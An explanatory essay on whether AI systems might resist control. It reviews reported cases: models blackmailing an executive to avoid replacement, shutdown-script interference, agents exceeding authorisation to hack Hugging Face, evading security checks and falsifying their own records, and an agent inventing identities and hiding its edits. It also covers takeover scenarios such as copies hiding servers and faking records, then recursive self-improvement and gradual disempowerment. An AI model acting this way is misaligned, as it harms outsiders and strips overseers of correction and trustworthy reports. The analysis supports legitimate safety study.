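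Southan and colleagues give an example, simplified here, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but by then she no longer wants to paint it, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. They conclude that she is not irrational at any moment.

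A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one.

Whether the critic is right depends on how an agent values its own future. Imagine an agent that can make ten paperclips a day for ten days. After the first day, it could change its goal to baking cakes and bake ten a day instead. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 100 and changing it scores only ten. If it judges each day by the goal it has that day, both plans score 100, so it has no reason to protect its present goal.

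Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the second kind of agent would want to give itself the easiest goal it could find. If it could come to value the passing of each second, it would earn 86,400 points a day for doing nothing. It would be much less likely to fight anyone over its goals, but it would be useless for making paperclips. The same participant expected developers to build agents of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful agents that aren't.

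Southan called this plausible but replied that the paper targets only the claim that rationality alone would make any superintelligence protect its goal. An argument based on what developers are likely to build is different and needs more assumptions. That seems right, and it changes the question from what rational agents are like to what the systems produced by training are like.

### What training would have to do

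The theorem can support a forecast about real systems only if training reasonably often leaves them with goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, explicitly assume that an agent learns a goal during training and that this goal is drawn at random from a "training-compatible goal set", with every member equally likely. The set contains the many goals that would have earned the same rewards in training, as collecting keys and opening chests did for the agent described earlier.

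Under these assumptions, they show that changing an agent's goal can make the agent avoid shutdown in a new situation without changing the rewards it got in training. Both goals fit those rewards equally well, so the agent is likely to end up with one that leads it to avoid shutdown.

The small case shows how much this depends on what training covers. Suppose training teaches the agent to prefer A to B but never includes shutdown or C. Of the 24 orders, 12 fit this training, and shutdown is best in three of them, so the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is still 75%, as it was before training. If training also teaches the agent to prefer shutdown to A, only four orders fit. Shutdown is best in three of those, so the chance that the agent avoids it falls to 25%.

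The system might still prefer C, which it never encountered in training. If there were nine unfamiliar states instead of one, shutdown would be best only 25% of the time, even after this training. An opportunity to gain lasting power over people would be one of these unfamiliar states.

The assumption of an even draw is the weakest part of this reasoning because, as Thorstad argues, training doesn't pick at random from all the goals that fit. A model that has accepted shutdown in thousands of different tasks might learn a general rule to stop when people ask, and would then choose shutdown over all nine unfamiliar states. It might also learn to stop only when little is at stake. Both rules fit the training equally well, and we can't tell by counting them which one a model is more likely to learn.

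Ngo and colleagues (2022) claim in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. If a system with such a goal behaved well in training to avoid penalties, the high rewards it earned would strengthen that goal.

If this is right, training could entrench a bad goal instead of removing it. But the system would need to have that goal already. A system that wants what its developers intended would earn the same rewards, which would strengthen its goal just as much. The mechanism therefore explains how a power-seeking goal could survive training better than it explains how one would arise. Reward hacking is a more direct route to power-seeking. If a system gets higher scores during training by seizing resources or getting past restrictions, training teaches it to do so, even if it had no hidden goal beforehand.

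## What tests and incidents show about agents acting against instructions

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI agents will break rules. In 2026, agents that companies and governments were testing broke into the computers of real organisations.

For each case, it helps to ask whether the action served the assigned task or some other end, whether the system recognised that the action was out of bounds, and whether it resisted any attempt to stop or correct it. An agent that misread its instructions may only need clearer ones, but one that understands a rule and breaks it is harder to fix. People who talk about losing control fear an agent that also resists correction.

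### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers jobs at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managed a company's email and had instructions to promote American industry. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair.

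Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's account of the study.

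The researchers also told models not to endanger people and not to use anyone's private life as leverage. In one comparison, these instructions cut blackmail from 96% of runs to 37%. In that 37%, the model broke a rule it had just been given, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. It may have behaved better because it suspected a test, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs could explain part of the gap.

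Uuk and colleagues raise two doubts about whether the study shows self-preservation. Some models justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own survival. The scenario also made harm the only way to keep pursuing the goal, so it may have measured problem-solving instead. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may treat a secret affair in the first few emails as a detail it is meant to use.

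The blackmail therefore served the assigned goal, the model's continued operation, or both, and the scenario can't fully distinguish between them. Some models used blackmail even though it broke an explicit rule. Replacing a model is one way to correct it, so they were also resisting correction, but the fictional scenario made resistance the obvious next step.

### The shutdown script

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. Models worked through a series of simple maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

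OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been instructed to allow it, and in seven when it had.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, thought that much of this resistance to shutdown came from ambiguous instructions. Palisade had asked the models to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but had not made clear which instruction took priority. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing. When the researchers reran the test and stated that shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini resisted at all.

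This behaviour looks more like a response to conflicting instructions than an attempt at self-preservation. That is only partly reassuring, because people often give conflicting instructions. Someone who needs to stop an agent in a hurry may not have told it beforehand which instruction takes priority.

Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues then ran a much larger set of tests on 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference in any version of the test was 97%. Resistance varied with how clearly the instruction was worded and whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

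Ambiguity can't explain all of this, but a simple drive to survive doesn't fit well either. The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is meant to outrank the user's. A drive to survive would not obviously make the location of the instruction matter.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of Palisade's results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will too, and that some will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests support the first claim but provide little evidence about the third, because a model that skips a shutdown to finish a maths problem has not had to weigh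 anything against finishing it.

### What chimpanzees taught psychologists about controls

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a broader criticism, comparing research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan, admirers concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

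Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are repeating these mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, using too few control conditions and describing models in words that assume intentions nobody has shown. The shutdown tests show the value of a control. The figure fell from 79 in 100 to zero after one clarification, which makes self-preservation a much less convincing explanation for the first result.

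Their criticism is more about why an agent blackmails someone than about how dangerous that is, because a blackmail message can do harm whatever prompted it. But if agents do it because the situation resembles a thriller, they should rarely do it in ordinary offices, whereas a general tendency to protect themselves would show up there too.

### OpenAI's agents and an imaginary examiner

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. The instructions said that any other method would fail. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified weakness, though this was unintended.

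OpenAI invited three investigators from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. They spent six days at the company and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

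OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts to see how they got the flag. OpenAI had set up no such inspection. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to deceive the scorer the agents expected.

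About 700 agents joined the attack. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
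| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but the pattern suggests that most agents were trying to get a passing score, the objective they had been given, by means the instructions ruled out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents pursued the score instead of what it was supposed to measure.

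Some agents went further and took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. One agreed to finish early under pressure from other agents, though it had much of its working budget left. Many of these agents thought the imaginary scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which could explain why they treated strangers' requests as instructions.

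METR's findings in August indicate that the agents knew they were exceeding their authority, although Fortune (2026) had suggested a month earlier that they might not have considered the work cheating. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems, and METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One declined to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. These objections rarely changed much. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

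None of the agents alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents had considered it, and one of those dismissed the idea because reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task.

It is much less clear whether the agents would have resisted correction, because nobody tried to correct them during the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

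Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. In METR's examples, agents that lost access noted it and waited, or told the others that the route was closed. That is a mild response, but it was to the loss of a stolen password rather than to an order from their operator.

The agents worked around automated security checks that blocked their next step. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments, and the reasoning behind them was about the scorer rather than people. Even so, an agent that can alter its records, for whatever reason, is a problem for operators who rely on those records to supervise it.

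METR's investigators describe the limits of their account at length. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

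OpenAI's own inquiry partly explains the agents' behaviour. According to The Next Web, it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists persistence as a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment. OpenAI can't simply train persistence away, because an agent that gives up quickly on an impossible task is less useful on hard ones.

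### Three break-ins that Anthropic found in its records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of them. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In each case, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

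Claude therefore had a reason to treat real computers as fake. The three models reacted differently when the evidence began to suggest that the computers were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

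Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this objection, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. It did not reconsider when outside systems began to install the package.

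The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. When it noticed that the computer it had reached was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Given the false instructions, that is reasonable for much of what happened, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, yet its detailed account describes this rationalisation in only two of the four runs. Anthropic is also judging its own product, although it has been arranging an outside review by METR.

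Nobody intervened during the runs, so they don't show whether the models would have resisted intervention. The internal model did correct itself. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against inferring a trend, because the three situations differed and nobody designed them as a comparison.

### Fake identities on a public project

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving one of their own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

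AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed models with safety training would not need that instruction.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

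Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to resisting correction, because the agent responded to a person's objection by hiding what it had done. But that person had no part in the agent's task and no authority over it. AISI ended every run within an hour of discovering the activity. It reports no attempt by an agent to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's systems.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task, and that deception "emerged as a by-product". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. The mistake can't be the whole cause, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI has mixed evidence about whether the agent knew the people it was deceiving were real.

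Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). But most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced one another, these nine are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent cases would be.

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122 is about 2,000 times Anthropic's six in 141,006, but that doesn't show that AISI's agents were 2,000 times more likely to misbehave. An agent can attack an outsider only if it can reach one, and AISI's agents all had open internet access, while Anthropic's had it only where something had been set up wrongly.

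On the same day that AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation reported further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A fault peculiar to one company's tests is therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour. But these were hacking exercises, which reward an agent for breaking into systems, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent with an ordinary task, such as booking flights, would do anything similar.

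### How the three views read the answers

| Case | End served | Did the system register a limit? | Did it resist correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests | The assigned goal, staying in operation, or both | Yes, in runs with an explicit rule | Yes, in a story built around it |
| Shutdown tests | Mostly finishing the problems | Depends on the wording | Yes, at rates that depend on the wording |
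| OpenAI's agents | A passing score, and other agents' scores | Yes, in many transcripts | No operator tried; agents evaded automated checks |
| Anthropic's incidents | The assigned challenge | Differs between models | Nobody tried; one model stopped by itself |
| AISI's incident | The assigned challenge | Unclear | One agent hid its actions from an outsider who objected |

Someone who holds the classical view can see instrumental convergence in these answers without assuming that any system had a strange final goal. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought credentials or infrastructure, which would help with almost any hacking task. The AISI agent acquired false identities for a similar reason. A goal that came from someone else and lasted a few days was enough to lead these agents to seek resources that nobody had offered them.

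The agents that gave up their own runs are hard to reconcile with a simple version of instrumental convergence, on which we would expect them to keep going. Its defenders can answer that survival is useful only when it serves a goal, and these agents thought their own runs were already lost. That is a good answer, but it means an observer had to know the agents' goals to predict whether they would preserve themselves. Critics of instrumental convergence such as Gallow have made a similar point.

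Amodei's view explains the odd details better. Agents were excited to discover other agents, appealed to fairness and went along with an attack because their peers had joined it. People do these things too, and a model could have picked them up from human writing. Rewarded cheating also led to wider misconduct, much as researchers found when they trained models to cheat. But training in teamwork could explain the loyalty just as well, and none of the inquiries has tested one explanation against the other. One agent had the power to delete Hugging Face's running machines but held back because of the ethical risk, although it kept using its stolen access.

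People who see AI as a tool hold that every incident in 2026 began with something people did. OpenAI set tasks that could not be solved and let an evaluation continue after a warning. Anthropic told its model something false, and AISI left internet access open without monitoring it in real time. Each of these problems has a practical remedy, and AISI has begun introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what the agents did "genie behavior", which emphasises a wish carried out badly.

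This reading explains Anthropic's incidents well but is a weaker explanation of OpenAI's, in which agents wrote down the limits of what they were authorised to do and then exceeded them. A simple tool can't do that. When an agent does, describing the limit more clearly may not be enough, and somebody has to build a barrier that works whether or not the agent complies. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since their case rests on such barriers. LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is hard to reconcile with the agents' own notes that nobody had asked them to do it.

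On Planned Obsolescence, an investigator who worked on the METR report called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. These cases show that agents can do serious damage while pursuing somebody else's goal, even as they record that they shouldn't. The cases can be explained without assuming that the system had a lasting goal of its own.

### A review of 19 studies

The controlled experiments take place in artificial settings, and the real-world incidents had no controls. To judge the strength of the experimental evidence, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and assessed how well they supported the claim that AI systems have each of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control.

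Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment (external validity). A majority vote settled disagreements. A study with mostly good ratings could make a property "highly plausible" or, if its evidence pointed the other way, "highly implausible". Mostly cautious ratings led to "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and one failing rating made the study's evidence "speculative".

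| Property | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |

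The assessments add up to 25 because some studies covered several properties. No study received a good rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that it points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, and are not estimating a probability.

Properties with the same label differ widely in how much evidence supports them. Strategic deception has seven assessments, while goal misgeneralisation has the same label based on a single study, which the reviewers suspect may have measured something else. By the reviewers' estimate, a stricter standard would make six of the eight properties speculative and leave only strategic deception as weakly plausible. A more lenient standard would raise deception and agency to highly plausible. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, but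 they point out that even this selection supported nothing stronger than "weakly plausible".

The review's evidence was most disputed for situational awareness, a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. The strongest study found that models lacked it, and some of the positive results might reflect memorised test questions. But the review covers only systems available by mid-2025, a year before the incidents. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were planning around how they expected a scorer to judge them, and Mythos 5 was weighing evidence about whether it was in a simulation. Both reasoned at length about their situations but reached false conclusions, and these errors made them more dangerous.

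### What stronger evidence would look like

Investigators could start by repeating the incidents under controlled conditions, changing one thing at a time. OpenAI could give the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without an explicit ban on touching outside systems. If the attacks disappeared when every task was solvable, poor test design would be the main cause. If they continued despite a clear ban, the tendency would have a deeper cause than test design. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. METR would also like models retrained without particular parts of their training data, which could show where a behaviour came from.

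The largest gap in the evidence is about how agents respond to correction. Outside the shutdown tests, hardly anyone has recorded what an agent does when its legitimate operator tells it to stop in the middle of a long task and stopping means failing the task. A test of this would have to use plain wording, so that a conflict between instructions could not explain the result, and should include agents that have already broken a rule and have something to hide.

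It would also need many runs. If an agent obeys in all of 100 independent runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate 100 clean runs would happen about 5% of the time. In general, *n* runs without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and matching the one-in-a-million standard for warhead accidents would take about three million. Sandia could never have tested that many switches, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a few days.

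The arithmetic applies only to situations like the ones tested. A warhead's switch behaves the same way in a laboratory fire as in a real one, but a model may act differently when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers would have to make tests hard to tell from real work, or measure how much that belief changes the model's behaviour. Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone can make tests for the most dangerous properties fully realistic, because such a test of whether an agent would escape human control would have to give it a real chance to escape.

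## Could such a system take control?

An AI system's capacity for harm has no fixed limit, whereas engineers know a warhead's maximum yield before it leaves the factory. The AI system's capacity depends on its skill, how many copies are running and what people have connected it to, and an operator can change the last two in an afternoon.

A system that sought control might still fail to get it. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AI power-seeking which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access and persistence as properties that a system would need in combination to take control. A highly capable system would lack access if it had no outside connection, or persistence if its operators wiped it every hour.

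### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough chips to run many copies of it. Karnofsky used estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the makers of the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do any work a person can do remotely, so the copies could earn money, rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

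People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks the copies would find some that were safe from shutdown. They might use money or threats to get people to rent property for them, or fake records so that a company's servers seemed to be doing ordinary work. He expects the copies to behave well until enough of them could act together, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to overthrow people and coordinate to do it, and his conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If 300 million copies were running and 30 million of them turned on people, the other 270 million could help to stop them. But copies that stay out of an attack may not help to stop it. For example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them alerted a person.

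The AI systems in Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" are skilled and fast as well as numerous. He asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when 50 million geniuses, who can think ten times as fast as anyone else, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a competent adviser might call this the most serious threat in a century.

He considers the systems' lack of bodies the best objection. He answers that they could take over self-driving cars and existing robots or design new ones, and that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. This is convincing for jobs such as renting a server or hiring a courier, but less so for a long conflict, in which the systems would need power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people now run.

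### Intelligence is not power

In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think the word "superintelligence" conflates capability with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so no system can remove them by improving its own design. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Narayanan also compares AI with the internet, which took a few decades to reshape office work.

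Physical processes also cause delays, as Amodei accepts. A laboratory project might take ten months, with five spent thinking and five waiting for cells to grow. A system that thinks ten times as fast would cut the thinking to half a month, but the project would still take five and a half months, and even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce that to five.

These limits most constrain systems that need someone's permission to act. The agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public project failed because a maintainer rejected the code, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone's consent.

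Defenders will also have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people owe their abilities mostly to their tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. Defenders also start with the law, the armed forces and the electricity supply on their side. Karnofsky replies that these advantages do not help if the defenders' own AI systems side with the attackers. Defenders can therefore rely on AI only as far as they have grounds to trust it, and those grounds are weaker if every system comes from the same few base models.

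Even a successful takeover might not kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are widely scattered and live in very different circumstances. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster isn't enough to show that.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

Many takeover scenarios rely on AI systems helping to build better ones, which help to build better ones still. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this loop had already started, and that within one or two years one generation of models might be building the next without people. But even full automation would not guarantee runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

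Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The condition is:

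return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

Greater efficiency means reaching the same capability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume efficiency has tripled each year while research effort grew at about the same rate, so they set the return to research at 1. Research effort then has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, because the easier discoveries come first.

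They estimate the last term at 6.5, so raising efficiency by roughly 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15) adds one point to the index. Each point must then raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next one.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

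That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the threshold depends on which one is right. If their other values stay the same, it moves as follows:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. Other errors could mean that the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If so, each unit of effort is producing less progress, which raises the threshold.

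A shortage of something other than intelligence, such as computing power, could also end an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A million automated researchers with good ideas might therefore have to wait for chips to test them. Progress could also stay narrow, with rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and slow gains in messier work, which a system would have to do a lot of to take control of a society.

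*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on figures from a single company. In its model, improvements that spread between organisations can make progress self-amplifying across the industry even when no organisation could achieve this alone. Self-amplification can also begin before progress visibly speeds up.

AI systems could become dangerous enough to take control even if they improve at a steady pace, without self-sustaining acceleration. Faster progress would leave people less time to notice failures and build safeguards.

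### What current systems can do

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

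A 50% success rate is useful in an employee whose work someone checks, but poor for a secret plot. A plan of ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts if the outcomes were independent. If 1,000 copies tried separately, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 62%. But nearly all the others would fail, and any of those failures could expose the plot. An agent that could notice and repair its own mistakes would do better.

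Models' skill also varies widely between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports in which models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but solved few complex debugging problems. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons about AI research, up from 50% for its 2025 models. These are companies' assessments of their own products, and they concern research more than conflict.

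To survive a shutdown, a system would probably have to copy itself to computers beyond its operator's control. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on skills needed for this, but cautions that success in its tests does not show that a model could copy itself this way under real-world conditions. Uuk and colleagues judged earlier evidence for autonomous replication to be speculative.

The attack on Hugging Face is a better guide to real conditions in one respect, because the agents faced a real company's defences. They were skilled enough to get in but lost access within days. But they were trying to pass a test, so the episode can't show how hard they would have worked to survive.

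### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any system taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they cannot function without people.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and unintentionally when they work and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because other people earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer earns a wage.

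If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who no longer needs the strikers. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide. A state that gets most of its money from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the companies earning those profits can spend some of them lobbying for more automation.

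This could happen while people were getting richer. An economy might start with people directing 95% of spending and AI systems directing 5%. If human spending then grew by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%, people would have almost 50% more to spend after 20 years, but their share would have fallen to 42%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic necessities.

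This could happen without any machine having a harmful goal. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, and each owner could be making a sensible choice given what competitors were doing. Making each AI system obedient would therefore not prevent it, as Kulveit and colleagues stress. It could happen even if every system were only a tool, because a society can become dependent on tools.

The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, perhaps before AI can replace them. A rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers act on what they believe, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself change a society's course just as abruptly. There is already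 some resistance to AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition got at least 20 US data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in others, as when companies use their wealth to sway voters who might have protected jobs. Jedlička's objection is most persuasive about an early stage, when workers can still bring a company to a halt, and the reply is most persuasive about a late one, when employers and governments have stopped needing people. Early resistance could change the outcome, but people would have to act while AI was still making most of them better off. Jedlička also expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

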